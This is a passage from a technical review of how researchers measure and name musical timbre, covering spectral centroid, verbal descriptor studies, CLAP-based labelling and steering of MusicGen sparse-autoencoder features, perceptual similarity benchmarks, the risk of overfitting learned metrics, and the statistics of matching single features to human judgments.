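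Researchers also compute the centroid in different ways. Schubert and Wolfe weighted each frequency by its power, the square of its amplitude, which gives 257 Hz instead of 314 Hz for the earlier example note. Saitis and Siedenburg computed the centroid after passing the sound through a filter that imitates the ear. All the evidence above comes from single notes, and Schubert and Wolfe leave open whether the centroid still works when several notes sound together, as they do in most of Paek and colleagues' recordings.

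### What words add

Words can describe qualities that have no agreed measurement, such as "woody" or "bell-like". They may also carry much of the same information as dissimilarity ratings. Saitis and Siedenburg cite several studies, including Zacharakis and colleagues' 2015 laboratory study of English and Greek speakers, in which maps made from dissimilarity ratings had a lot in common with maps made from ratings on verbal scales.

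Words for timbre don't always keep their meaning in translation. Speakers of English, Japanese, Bengali and Sinhala judged a small set of processed guitar sounds. The groups shared the two main dimensions of a timbre space, but they generally used directly translated adjectives in different ways. Two people can therefore hear the same difference and disagree about whether "bright" describes it, so the label on a feature is partly a claim about English usage.

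The most detailed English vocabulary comes from Lindsey Reymore and David Huron. *Predicting Timbre Traits for Interpretable Assessment of Musical Sound Synthesizers* (Chasle Cauchy, Tailleur and colleagues, 2026) describes how Reymore and Huron built it. Open-ended interviews with 23 musicians produced 77 categories of description. Another 460 musicians rated 20 instruments on these categories, and Reymore and Huron used musicians' comments and a statistical analysis of the ratings to reduce the categories to 20 dimensions. These include "sparkling/brilliant", "woody", "raspy/grainy" and "ringing/long decay". None of the dimensions is "bell-like", which would probably be a mixture of "ringing", "resonant" and "metallic".

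The musicians in these studies imagined a typical sound of each instrument and rated it without hearing any sounds. In a later study, Reymore used the same procedure with 243 musicians to profile 34 instruments on all 20 dimensions. The profiles therefore describe how musicians expect a cello to sound in general, and a particular cello note may be quite different.

Reymore, Noble and colleagues measured this variation in *Timbre Semantic Associations Vary Both Between and Within Instruments*. They played 540 people a low, a middle and a high note from each of eight instruments and asked them to rate how well each of the 20 descriptions fitted, from 1 to 5. When the researchers grouped the notes by their ratings, the vibraphone was the only instrument whose three notes formed their own group. The other groups mostly followed pitch, so the bass clarinet's high note was grouped with the middle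 notes of the oboe, flute and trumpet.

Pitch alone explained 29% of the variance in ratings of "sparkling, brilliant, bright", almost as much as instrument and register together (30%). Register, a note's position within its own instrument's range, explained 16% by itself. For "deep, thick, heavy", pitch explained 54% and register 29%. The comparison slightly favours pitch, because it had nine categories in the analysis and register had three. Even so, listeners could call a feature "bright" when it responds only to high notes.

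Some words also worked much better than others. The low cello averaged 4.76 for "deep, thick, heavy", and listeners largely agreed. For "brassy, metallic", the averages of all 24 notes lay between 2.21 and 2.96, even though the set included a trumpet and a trombone. These sounds could hardly test a feature named "brassy", because listeners barely distinguished them on that scale. A high violin note had the highest average for both "percussive" and "ringing, long decay", although the violinist sustained it with the bow. Its ratings for these words varied widely, so listeners may have understood the descriptions differently or heard something in the note that the words do not obviously describe.

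The form of the question also affects ratings. Reymore and colleagues discuss an experiment in which sound designers changed a synthesised sound to make it, for instance, rougher, and then rated the new sound against the original. Register had no significant effect on these comparisons. One explanation is that people comparing a sound with a reference no longer count the reference's pitch as part of its quality. If so, researchers testing whether a feature tracks brightness separately from pitch should ask for comparisons with a reference at the same pitch.

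### Labels produced by software

Singh and colleagues labelled their MusicGen features automatically, using classifiers and a language model, and neither source of labels was designed for timbre. The classifiers chose from lists of genres, moods, instruments and general music tags. The language model's instructions gave examples of concepts, including salsa, piano, reverberation and "serene woodwinds arrangement", but no quality such as brightness or roughness. The model could name other concepts, but a feature for bright sounds that occurred mostly in flute music would very likely have been labelled "flute".

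This may also help explain why participants were more confident in the classifiers' tags than in the language model's descriptions, since confidence depends partly on the kind of label being judged. It is easier to be sure that three clips share a piano than that they share a "chill dance rhythm".

The researchers judged how well the labels fitted using CLAP, the model that scores how well a text matches a sound. When they compared four versions of the language model Gemini, the oldest version's labels scored highest. That version may have been the best at describing music, but it is at least as likely that CLAP's scores are a poor measure of label quality. The researchers call the result surprising and acknowledge that relying on CLAP has significant limitations.

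CLAP also judged the steering. For each feature $j$, the researchers changed MusicGen's activations while it generated music from the prompt "Simple melody":

$$x' = x + \alpha \beta w_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's direction, $\beta$ is its strongest activation on its top clips, and $\alpha$ sets the strength, here 1. They counted a success when CLAP found the steered music closer than the unsteered version to the feature's ten top clips. Between 15% and 35% of features succeeded, depending on the SAE, or 268 of 1,071 in total.

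That is 25%, while a change that moved the score up or down at random would succeed half the time. The count is therefore no evidence that steering works in general, and some of the successes could be luck. Full-strength steering may damage the music in most cases.

A small listening test gives better evidence, though only for the 50 most steerable features. Ten people each heard ten sets of clips and chose which of three versions best matched a clip representing the feature. They chose the steered version 66 times out of 100, the unsteered version 17 times, and a version steered by the same amount in a random direction 17 times. The random version is a good control because it rules out the possibility that any equally strong change would match as well. The listeners compared sounds without seeing a label, so their choices confirm that these features change the music in a characteristic way,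 but the features' names could still be wrong.

Chasle Cauchy and colleagues tested more directly whether CLAP can recognise timbre words. They used about 11 hours of isolated notes from 31 instruments and compared predictions for each trait with the musicians' ratings in Reymore's profiles. When the predictions were based on how close CLAP placed each sound to each trait's text, the correlation was 0.101. It rose to 0.663 when they trained a single layer of weights to predict the 20 traits from CLAP's internal description of the sound, testing each time on an instrument left out of training.

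The contrast suggests that CLAP holds a good deal of information about timbre that it does not use when matching sounds to words. This is a problem for any pipeline that ranks timbre labels by CLAP score, although CLAP may do much better with genres and instruments, which make up most of the labels that Singh and colleagues gave it.

The 0.663 is itself probably inflated, because it pools 20 traits and 31 instruments into 620 points, so differences between traits contribute to it. If musicians rate most instruments high on "sustained" and low on "watery", a predictor that gives every instrument the same average profile will achieve a positive correlation without using any audio. The trained model could learn these averages from the other 30 instruments, but the direct comparison with text could not. Correlations within each trait would show how much of the gain is real.

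Chasle Cauchy and colleagues compare their result with a figure of 0.698 for human ratings. That figure measures how well individual musicians' ratings agree with the average, so it is not a noise ceiling, and a good model could score well above it.

Because the profiles came from imagined sounds, every note of an instrument received the same profile in training. The lowest and highest notes of the cello counted as equally "sparkling" and equally "rumbling", though Reymore and colleagues' listeners rated such notes very differently. Training therefore penalises the model for giving different scores to notes that people hear differently, and rewards it for recognising the instrument. The model can still detect gross faults. A synthesised wood block scored 0.32 for "percussive", against 0.93 in the musicians' profile, and its spectrogram showed a sustained sound where a real wood block dies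 away at once. But a feature that agrees with the model's "woody" score may only be responding to instruments that musicians think of as woody.

Language models can also predict timbre from words. In *Structural and Representational Agency in LLM-Driven Timbre Generation and Interpolation*, Cameron and Blackwell (2026) asked two models to place 52 words, such as "velvety" and "clangorous", on seven scales including brightness, roughness and warmth. The models received a few numerical examples but no audio. The smaller model's answers had an average correlation of 0.357 with the reference values, and its errors were larger than if it had always guessed the average. The larger model reached a correlation of 0.729 and did clearly better than guessing the average.

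So a capable language model has learned a fair amount about how people use timbre words. The test was easy in places, though, because the 52 words include the adjectives for all seven scales, such as "bright", "rough" and "warm". Cameron and Blackwell also took the reference values from AudioCommons, a set of statistical models that predict listeners' ratings from a recording, so the correlations compare the language model's predictions with those of other models, not with ratings from listeners. They ran AudioCommons on three recordings for each word, all of which 12 raters had matched with the right word out of four.

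More worryingly for naming features, a plausible label doesn't require listening. A language model that recognises a harpsichord can call the feature "bright, metallic" because texts describe harpsichords that way. The description might suit the instrument even if the feature responds to something else in the clips, such as a style of ornament.

### When the measurement and the word agree

Suppose that a feature's activity rises with the centroid and that a labelling system has independently called it "bright". This is convergent evidence, and how much it is worth depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes. Say that 10% of candidate features really track brightness, and that each check passes 80% of these and 20% of the others. Of the features that pass one check, about 31% are correct:

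$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 0.31.$$

If the errors are independent, the proportion among features that pass both is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8^2}{0.1 \times 0.8^2 + 0.9 \times 0.2^2} = 0.64.$$

But if both checks always pass and fail the same features, the second adds nothing and the figure stays at 31%.

Pitch is an obvious source of shared error. High notes usually have high centroids, and people also call them bright, so a feature for high notes can pass both checks for brightness. Playing effort can have the same effect. Software can also introduce shared errors. AudioCommons computes its ratings from measurements that include the centroid, so its agreement with the centroid is partly built in. When CLAP both selects a feature's label and evaluates the steering, the same CLAP error can produce a wrong label and then appear to confirm it.

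Carefully chosen sounds can remove a shared error once someone has identified it. Marozeau and de Cheveigne's *The effect of fundamental frequency on the brightness dimension of timbre* used 24 synthetic tones that combined six centroids with four fundamental frequencies spanning 18 semitones. With such tones, a brightness feature should become more active as the centroid rises at any fixed pitch, whereas a feature for high notes should change only with pitch. The same method works for loudness or attack time, but it requires a property that researchers know how to vary.

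Researchers have no agreed measurement to vary when testing the bell-like feature in MusicGen, so they have to rely on words. Cameron and Blackwell's 52 words include "tintinnabular", meaning that something rings like bells, and a researcher could check whether the feature is more active on the three recordings for this word than on those for "metallic" or "glassy". All 12 raters matched each recording with its word, so these are clear cases. If the feature did not activate on them, its name would be in serious doubt, but a strong response would not show which other ringing sounds also activate it.

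## Comparing a model's distances with listeners' ratings

If a network represents timbre as people hear it, sounds that people find similar should produce similar activations. Researchers can test this by measuring the distance between the network's activations for two sounds and comparing it with listeners' dissimilarity rating for the same pair. The test doesn't require a descriptor or vocabulary, so it can cover qualities that have neither, such as whatever makes a sound bell-like.

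### From activations to a score

The first step is to turn each sound into a fixed-length list of numbers, called its representation. Many networks process sound in short steps and produce longer lists for longer notes, so Tian and colleagues either average over time or pad the shorter sound in each pair with silence.

The next step is to choose a distance. One option is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Another is the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two lists:

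$$d_{\cos}(x, y) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}.$$

Suppose a network represents a clarinet as (1, 2), an oboe as (2, 4) and a trumpet as (2, 1). On a scale from 1 to 9, listeners rate the clarinet and oboe 3.4 apart and the clarinet and trumpet 5.0 apart. The average ratings in the whole dataset run from 2 to 8, and we rescale them to run from 0 to 1.

| Pair | Rating | Rescaled rating | Straight-line distance | Cosine distance |
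|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarinet and oboe | 3.4 | 0.23 | 2.24 | 0 |
| Clarinet and trumpet | 5.0 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.20 |

These three sounds form a triplet, with the clarinet as the reference. Triplet agreement is the share of triplets in which the sound closer to the reference is the same for the model as for the listeners. Here the listeners choose the oboe. It is also closer by cosine distance, but not by straight-line distance, so the same activations can pass or fail depending on which distance is used.

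Tian and colleagues count a triplet only if its two rescaled ratings differ by more than 0.1, because listeners may not notice smaller differences. The ratings above differ by 0.27, so the triplet counts. If listeners had rated the clarinet and trumpet 3.8 apart, the difference would have been 0.07 and the triplet would not have counted.

A margin of 0.1 is probably too small to remove all the doubtful cases. Pascal and Lagrange put the typical standard deviation of ratings, also on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.1 times the square root of the number of listeners. This implies a standard error of about 0.1 for an average rating and about 0.14 for the difference between two averages. A difference just above the margin would have the wrong sign roughly one time in four, and in those cases a model with the correct order would be scored as wrong.

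Another remedy is to drop the triplets on which people disagree. *Music Similarity Estimation from Jukebox Embeddings* (2026) uses a set of 4,000 triplets of music clips. The set's creators removed those with low agreement, which left 879. Filtering makes the answers more reliable but the test easier, because the remaining triplets have obvious answers. It also requires individual responses, which the collection of timbre ratings lacks.

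Triplets make a dataset look larger than it is. The 18 sounds in the 1995 experiment by McAdams and colleagues give 2,448 triplets, but these all come from 153 ratings. One unreliable rating affects 32 triplets, so treating the triplets as independent greatly overstates the precision of the score.

Triplet agreement uses only the order of the distances, while the mean absolute error also uses their size. If three rescaled ratings are 0, 0.5 and 1 and the model's rescaled distances are 0, 0.25 and 1, the order matches perfectly and the correlation is 0.96, but the distances are off by 0.08 on average. Tian and colleagues similarly found that time–frequency scattering, the representation Lostanlen and colleagues used in their sorting study, ranked sounds moderately well but had large absolute errors.

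None of these scores can test whether the order of two sounds matters, because a model's distance from A to B is the same as from B to A. In *Acoustic and Categorical Dissimilarity of Musical Timbre*, musicians rated a recorded instrument followed by a digitally transformed sound as less different than the same two sounds in the opposite order. Averaging the ratings over both orders hides this effect, so it doesn't affect models' scores.

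### Results on 21 datasets

Tian and colleagues applied these scores to 21 datasets, with 334 sounds and 2,614 average ratings. This is far too little data to train a large network, so they used it only for testing. At most 248 of the sounds are separate recordings, because some datasets reuse sounds from others. For example, English and Greek speakers rated the same 24 tones. Treating one group's ratings as a model's distances and scoring them against the other group's could give a rough noise ceiling.

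The 18 representations in the comparison range from fixed formulas to large trained networks. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which engineers have long used for speech recognition, are among the simplest, with nothing learned from data. They are computed by measuring the energy in frequency bands spaced roughly like the ear's, taking logarithms and summarising the overall shape of the result, here with 40 numbers.

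The best results came from style embeddings, which researchers first developed to apply the style of one picture to the content of another. A style embedding summarises the activations of many units, at several depths in a network, over all positions in time and frequency. The most successful version uses each unit's mean and standard deviation. Another uses a number for each pair of units that reflects how strongly they are active together. Both discard information about when and at what frequency something happened in the sound.

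The mean-and-deviation version, applied to the sound-and-text model CLAP, matched listeners' ratings best. Style embeddings also beat the ordinary output of a network that Tian and colleagues had trained on 500,000 synthesiser sounds to infer the settings that produced each one. As training went on, that ordinary output matched listeners less well, while style embeddings from the same network continued to match them well. It is unclear why style embeddings work, because they differ from an ordinary output both in drawing on several depths of the network and in summarising over positions. Testing each change separately would show which one matters.

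Tian and colleagues write that style embeddings "remarkably outperform the others", but one of the paper's conference reviewers called the improvement from recent models modest and another called the gains marginal. MFCCs did better than many of the trained networks. CDPAM did poorly on musical timbre, even though it was trained on people's judgments of distorted speech.

More recent results on the same benchmark give a similar picture. Braun and Finkelstein (2026), in *FM Synthesizer Audio-Parameter Shared Embeddings*, trained networks to match sounds with settings of the Yamaha DX7, a synthesiser that builds complex tones from six simple oscillators. All the training sounds were single notes at one pitch. They compared three versions with other models:

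| Representation | Trained to | Triplet agreement |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP | match sounds with text | 70.8–71.8% |
| Three DX7 networks | match sounds with synthesiser settings | 68.1–71.3% |
| MFCCs | nothing | 68.7% |
| PANNs | recognise everyday sounds | 61.4% |
| Chance | | 50% |

PANNs scores 7 to 10 points lower than the DX7 audio networks despite having a very similar design, so the difference comes mostly from what the networks learned to do. A network that learns to recognise the sound of a dog or a car may learn to ignore the differences between two flute tones, which it would need to recover synthesiser settings.

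The differences among the top three rows are much less certain. Each DX7 result comes from a single training run, and averages over many datasets hide a lot of variation. *Acoustic Representations for Perceptual Timbre Similarity* (Vahidi, Hayes and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier version of the test, with separate results for 16 datasets. Agreement for MFCCs ranged from 41% to 73%. OpenL3, a trained network, beat MFCCs by 3 points on average, about the same as CLAP's lead in the table, but did worse on four datasets. The reviewers asked Tian and colleagues for a similar breakdown, which would show whether the best representation leads on nearly every dataset or ranks first because of a few.

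The percentages also depend on which triplets researchers include. MFCCs averaged 59% in the 2021 version and 68.7% in the later one. Much of this difference probably arises because Vahidi and colleagues compared only sounds among a reference's five nearest neighbours, which are the hardest to order, so a score of 65% could be good in one version and poor in the other.

### Fitting the distance to the ratings

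A plain distance counts every dimension equally. If a network has a few dimensions for timbre and thousands for other things, the others dominate the distance, and the score is low even though the network contains the right information. A learned metric avoids this by giving each dimension its own weight and adjusting the weights to fit the ratings. Pascal and Lagrange define it as

$$d_w(i,j)^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{w_k^2}\,(x_{ik} - x_{jk})^2,$$

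where $x_{ik}$ is the value of sound $i$ on dimension $k$. A small $w_k$ makes the dimension count for more, and a very large one effectively removes it. For each dataset, a program searches for the weights that make the distances correlate most strongly with the average ratings. The square of that correlation is the explained variance. The method resembles INDSCAL in weighting each axis, but INDSCAL works out a few axes from the ratings, whereas here the representation supplies thousands.

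Thoret and colleagues fitted learned metrics of this kind to the 17 older datasets, using a model of the auditory cortex. The model measures modulations, which are how quickly a sound's energy rises and falls and how closely spaced the peaks in its spectrum are. In *Music in Our Ears*, for instance, a violin's vibrato concentrates energy near six cycles per second, while the sudden onset of a piano note spreads energy over many rates. The model represents each sound with 30,976 numbers, one for each combination of 128 frequencies, 22 rates and 11 spacings.

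These metrics pointed to both generic acoustic correlates of timbre and correlates specific to each experiment. *The different facets of timbre* (Thoret, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2020) describes the specific ones as "context-driven". That description is plausible, since listeners attend to whatever varies within a set of sounds. But the metrics would also differ between experiments if each metric had partly fitted the errors in its experiment's ratings. Tian and colleagues note that neither this work nor Pascal and Lagrange's produced a single metric that generalises across all the datasets.

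Pascal and Lagrange fitted metrics to more representations, including MERT, a network trained on music. They joined 13 lists of 768 numbers from MERT into one vector with 9,984 dimensions. The table compares the explained variance for MERT, the cortical model and a simpler model of the inner ear (the cochlea).

| Sounds | Ratings | Cochlea, 128 weights | Cortex, 30,976 weights | MERT, 9,984 weights |
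|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, 16 sustained | 120 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Grey and Gordon, 16 with some spectra exchanged | 120 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| McAdams and colleagues, 18 synthesised | 153 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Lakatos, 18 percussion | 153 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| 15 clarinet tones | 105 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| 14 orchestral recordings | 91 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Median of all 17 datasets | | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.97 |

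Pascal and Lagrange conclude that recent audio networks combined with a learned metric can explain almost all the variance in human ratings. But they scored each metric on the same ratings they had fitted it to, so the 0.97 measures how well the metric fits known ratings and is weak evidence of how well it would predict new ones.

### More weights than ratings

The 14 orchestral recordings have 91 ratings, and the MERT metric has 9,984 weights, or about 110 per rating. That ratio makes a fit of 1.00 much less surprising.

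A small example shows why. Take three sounds, A, B and C, and a representation that gives each its own dimension, so that A is (1, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0) and C is (0, 0, 1). This representation contains no information about timbre, since it says only that the sounds are different. Writing $v_k$ for $1/w_k^2$, the squared distances are

$$AB^2 = v_1 + v_2, \quad AC^2 = v_1 + v_3, \quad BC^2 = v_2 + v_3.$$

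If listeners rate AB as 4, AC as 5 and BC as 6, setting $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ to 2.5, 13.5 and 22.5 reproduces the ratings exactly. If we shuffle the ratings so that AB is 6, AC is 4 and BC is 5, the values 13.5, 22.5 and 2.5 also give an exact fit. The explained variance is 1.00 both times, even though the shuffled ratings are assigned to the wrong pairs.

The same can happen with 14 sounds and thousands of dimensions. Even if every dimension contained random numbers, some set of weights could make the distances correlate almost perfectly with nearly any 91 ratings. (It helps that correlation ignores a constant added to every distance.)

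Real representations are less flexible than random numbers because many of their dimensions vary together. This may be why the cortical model, with three times as many weights as MERT, usually fits less well. When Pascal and Lagrange averaged MERT's 13 lists instead of joining them, the explained variance for the 14 recordings fell from 1.00 to 0.11, although 768 weights is still eight times the number of ratings. So the number of weights alone doesn't determine the fit, and MERT's high scores may partly reflect real information about timbre. Refitting the metric to shuffled ratings would be an easy way to find out how much. If shuffled ratings also gave 0.97, the original figure would not be evidence that MERT captures timbre.

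In a related test, Pascal and Lagrange added random noise to the ratings, fitted the metric to the noisy version and scored it against the originals. They used nine levels of noise, with five random draws at each. MERT had the highest explained variance when the noise was low. At higher levels, the cortical model lost accuracy more slowly. CLAP did fairly well at all levels.

This is a partial answer to the concern about overfitting. A metric that simply memorised the noisy ratings would also reproduce the noise, and its score against the originals would suffer. But it might not suffer much, because the noisy ratings still contain the original ones. If the original ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the noise has one of 0.1, a metric that memorised everything would still explain

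$$\frac{0.25^2}{0.25^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.86$$

of the variance in the originals. With noise of 0.49, which is the typical figure that Pascal and Lagrange give for 24 listeners, the same calculation gives about 0.21. Only a score clearly above these values would show that the representation helps to separate the ratings from the noise. Even then, the test involves the same sounds throughout, so it cannot show whether the metric works on a new instrument.

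A much smaller model predicted listeners' ratings less well for new sounds than for the sounds it was fitted to. *Acoustic and Categorical Dissimilarity of Musical Timbre* reports a regression that predicts ratings from differences in 34 acoustic descriptors, compressed into two components to limit overfitting. When the researchers fitted and tested it on the same set, it explained 79% of the variance for the 14 orchestral recordings and 84% for 14 transformed sounds. When they fitted it to one set and tested it on the other, it explained 57% and 58%. Two groups of musicians also rated the same mixed set of sounds. The model fitted to one group's ratings explained 81% or 82% of the variance in the other group's, depending on which group was used for fitting.

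New listeners therefore made almost no difference to the model's performance, but new sounds lowered it by about 20 to 25 percentage points. The drop might be larger with unrelated sounds, since the researchers made the transformed sounds partly from the recordings. Since a model with two components lost this much, it isn't safe to assume that one with 9,984 weights would keep its 0.97 on new sounds.

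A fair test has to hold out whole sounds. If researchers hold out only the rating for the flute and the horn, the metric can still learn a good deal about both from their other pairs. The best option is to fit the weights to some datasets and test them on others that share no sounds with the first group. *Modeling Timbre Similarity of Short Music Clips* also tests its models on unseen datasets, and it compares acoustic descriptors with each song's genre and release date as predictors of similarity, because two clips may sound alike only because they come from the same style and period.

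### Timbre or instrument recognition

A representation could also score well on new sounds by recognising instruments. For the 14 orchestral recordings, one version of the regression replaced the acoustic descriptors with four yes-or-no facts about each pair, such as whether the two instruments belonged to the same family and whether the player set both vibrating in the same way. These facts alone explained about 70% of the variance in the ratings.

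Listeners may still have been judging the sound, because instruments that work alike usually sound alike. The instrument's family was correlated with all 34 descriptors. But a network could come close to a good score just by sorting sounds into strings, brass and percussion. The cortical model could do this, since *Music in Our Ears* reports that a classifier using it identified 11 instruments with 98.7% accuracy.

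The clarinet tones are a useful check because recognising the instrument doesn't help to tell them apart. The representations rank quite differently here than on the other datasets, with MERT at its lowest explained variance (0.65) and the cortical model at one of its highest (0.98). Vahidi and colleagues, whose test used no fitted weights, found 88% agreement for scattering features on the clarinets, the highest figure for any representation on any dataset. They suggest that listeners had only acoustic cues to use. The set has only 15 tones from one study, but the results fit the idea that MERT distinguishes between instruments better than between timbres of one instrument. A researcher looking for a feature such as "bright" should give more weight to sets like this one.

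### One score for thousands of features

All of these scores measure a whole representation. Tian and colleagues point out that their scores do not show whether a model represents timbre separately from other things, and the scores are even less informative about any single feature.

Suppose a network has one feature for brightness and one for attack. Rotating its activations by 45 degrees produces a second network in which both features mix brightness and attack. As with a rotated timbre space, all the distances stay the same, including cosine distances. The two networks will therefore have identical triplet agreement on every dataset, even though only the first has a feature that can correctly be called "bright".

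A low score is equally uninformative about a single feature. If 2,048 dimensions vary by the same amount and only one tracks brightness, that dimension accounts for about 0.05% of the average squared distance. It could match listeners' brightness judgments perfectly and still have almost no effect on the score.

Learned metrics are different because each weight belongs to a particular dimension, so rotating the activations can change how well the metric fits. If a dimension received a large weight on several unrelated sets of sounds, that would be some evidence that listeners care about what it tracks. One small dataset cannot provide such evidence, because with 110 weights per rating, very different sets of weights can fit the ratings equally well. A dimension may have a large weight in one of these sets and a weight of zero in another.

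## Linking similarity judgments to single features

A score for a whole representation cannot show which feature tracks brightness. Correlating every feature separately with the brightness axis of a timbre space and keeping the best match is unreliable, because an SAE can have 16,384 features, while Grey's timbre space has 16 sounds. With so many candidates and so few sounds, some feature will match the axis closely even if none of them has anything to do with timbre.

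### How good a match luck can produce

Suppose that the features are random numbers, independent of one another and of the axis. The usual significance test converts a correlation $r$ over $n$ sounds into

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}.$$

For 16 sounds and a correlation of 0.8, $t$ is $0.8\sqrt{14/0.36} \approx 4.99$. By the t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom, a random feature scores this high about once in 10,000 tries. Among 16,384 features, the expected number is

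$$16{,}384 \times 0.0001 \approx 1.6,$$

and the chance of at least one is about 80%. The best feature would typically correlate at about 0.82. If the researcher would accept a match with any of three axes, in either direction, there are six times as many chances and the typical best rises to 0.87. This is as high as the centroid's correlation with Grey's first axis when Siddiq and colleagues remeasured the sounds.

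Adding sounds helps far more than removing features. With the 4,697 features that Singh and colleagues kept, the typical best match to one axis over 16 sounds is still 0.79. With 16,384 features and the 42 sounds from the orchestral study by Elliott and colleagues, it is 0.57. With 1,854 items, it would be only 0.09.

The most convincing remedy is to choose the feature on one set of sounds and test it on another. The second test involves a single feature, so with 16 new sounds any correlation above 0.43 is significant at the usual 5% level. Without new sounds, the researcher has to correct for 16,384 comparisons, which raises the threshold to 0.88. Even the centroid's correlation on Grey's sounds would fall just below that. The two sets must not share any sounds, which the overlapping datasets in the timbre benchmark don't guarantee.

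Another remedy is a permutation test. The researcher shuffles the sounds' positions on the axis, searches all the features again and records the best correlation. After a thousand repetitions, the real best correlation should beat at least 95% of the shuffled ones. This works even though many SAE features are near-duplicates and most are inactive on most sounds. The calculation above treats features as independent random numbers, so it is only a rough guide for real SAE features.

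Each shuffled search must repeat every step of the real one. If the researcher picks the best feature first and then shuffles only for that feature, the test doesn't account for the other 16,383 features tried. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, redo the search for every shuffle when they match dimensions to hypotheses. When they test whole tables of similarities, they also move each item's row and column together, because all the values that involve one item depend on each other.

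A researcher can also name the feature before looking at any ratings. If its top clips suggest "bright" and nobody has yet compared it with the brightness axis, there is only one test, and the threshold is again a correlation of 0.43. Naming first helps less if many features get the same label. Among 50 random features labelled "bright", the best would typically correlate with the axis at 0.55.

### Single dimensions from millions of judgments

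Image researchers have reduced the problem by collecting far more data. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) provides 4.70 million similarity judgments by 12,340 people on pictures of 1,854 objects. The timbre benchmark has 2,614 average ratings, which would come from only about 105,000 responses even if 40 listeners had contributed to each.

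Participants saw three objects at a time and chose the odd one out. They gave no numerical ratings, so differences in how people use a rating scale could not affect the data. Covering every possible triplet would take 1.06 billion judgments, over 200 times as many as the researchers collected. But each triplet contains three pairs, so the average pair still appeared about eight times. The share of those appearances in which people chose the third object as the odd one out is an estimate of the pair's similarity.

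Martin Hebart, Charles Zheng and colleagues showed in 2020 how to extract single dimensions from the first 1.46 million of these judgments. Their method gives each object a list of numbers, none negative and most close to zero, and adjusts the numbers to predict people's choices. They found 49 dimensions, including "colorful" and "animal-related".

With the full data, Hebart and colleagues found 66 dimensions. Some of the new ones came from splitting older dimensions; for example, "green" separated from "plant-related". The number of dimensions therefore depends partly on the amount of data, not just on how many qualities people notice. The larger model predicted 64% of the choices left out of its training, where guessing would give 33% and the noise ceiling was about 68%. When the same person saw a triplet again, the ceiling was 86%. People may have remembered some of their answers, because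 the repeats came after only 16 to 20 other triplets. But the gap between the two ceilings suggests that stable differences between people matter for pictures, as they seem to for timbre.

Mahner and colleagues have since generalised the approach to any table of similarities. If $S$ is the table for $n$ items, their method looks for a smaller table $W$, with one row per item and one column per dimension, such that

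$$S \approx WW^\top, \qquad W \geq 0.$$

The similarity of items $i$ and $j$ is then $\sum_d w_{id}w_{jd}$, so a dimension adds to their similarity only if both items have it. Ringing adds 6 to the similarity of two bells with values of 2 and 3, but nothing to the similarity of a bell and a flute whose value is 0. The specificities in timbre spaces cannot represent a shared quality this way.

### Why the constraints can fix the axes

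Without the ban on negative numbers, $W$ could be rotated as freely as an unweighted timbre space, because rotating all the rows together leaves $WW^\top$ unchanged. Suppose sound A is ringing but not rough, at (2, 0), and sound B is rough but not ringing, at (0, 1). Any rotation would give at least one of them a negative number, which the ban rules out. The two dimensions can still be listed in the opposite order, but that doesn't affect their meaning.

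This works because each sound completely lacks one of the qualities. If A were at (2, 1) and B at (1, 2), the axes could turn by about 27 degrees in either direction before a negative number appeared. A penalty on the sum of the numbers, a common way to make them sparse, doesn't recover the original axes here. Turning as far as possible in either direction lowers the sum from 6 to about 5.4, so the constraints would produce one of two wrong answers.

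Non-negative dimensions suit qualities that many sounds lack, such as ringing or roughness, better than qualities that every sound has to some degree, such as brightness. They may be a better choice for "bell-like" than the axes of a timbre space.

In practice, the solutions are fairly stable. Mahner and colleagues ran their method 30 times from random starting points on each of their datasets, which covered human judgments, brain recordings, word associations and a vision model, but no sounds. Because the runs can end in different solutions, the researchers matched the dimensions across runs and kept the most typical run. Reliability across runs was above 0.82 for every dataset. They chose the number of dimensions by hiding some similarities and checking how well the rest predicted them. They warn that surplus dimensions can look meaningful while fitting only noise, so a dimension that is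 easy to name may not be real.

To name the 49 dimensions from 2020, the researchers showed 20 people objects from different levels of a dimension and asked what it represented. The listeners in Singh and colleagues' study heard only clips that activated a feature strongly. Including weaker examples makes some mistakes easier to catch. If a dimension's top pictures all show green plants, its name could be "green" or "plant", but a green car halfway down would suggest that "green" is the better name.

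*Core dimensions of human material perception* may be a better model for timbre research, since it concerns what things look like more than what they are. It identified 36 dimensions, such as "green" and "repetitive", from over 1.8 million triplet judgments of 600 photographs of 200 materials.

Once researchers have divided similarity into dimensions, they can compare a feature with one dimension instead of the whole similarity table. In simulations by Mahner and colleagues, this comparison detected real properties at noise levels where comparison with the whole table missed them. The advantage was largest for properties that contributed little to overall similarity, as a single timbre quality usually does. But the simulations used the correct number of dimensions, which a researcher with real ratings would have to estimate.

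Existing timbre studies are probably too small to link similarity judgments to single features. Describing the 18 sounds of the 1995 experiment with five dimensions would require estimating 90 numbers from 153 ratings, or 1.7 ratings per number. THINGS has 1.7 million pairs for about 122,000 numbers, or 14 pairs per number.

A useful study of ringing sounds would need thousands of judgments, not millions. Fifty sounds make 1,225 pairs, and about 3,300 triplet judgments would cover each pair eight times. Fifty listeners could each make 66 of them. The typical best match among 16,384 random features would still be 0.53, so a researcher would need a second set of sounds or a name chosen in advance. Triplets are also harder with sounds than with pictures, because listeners have to remember the first sound while they hear the third.

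### The number of dimensions depends on the task

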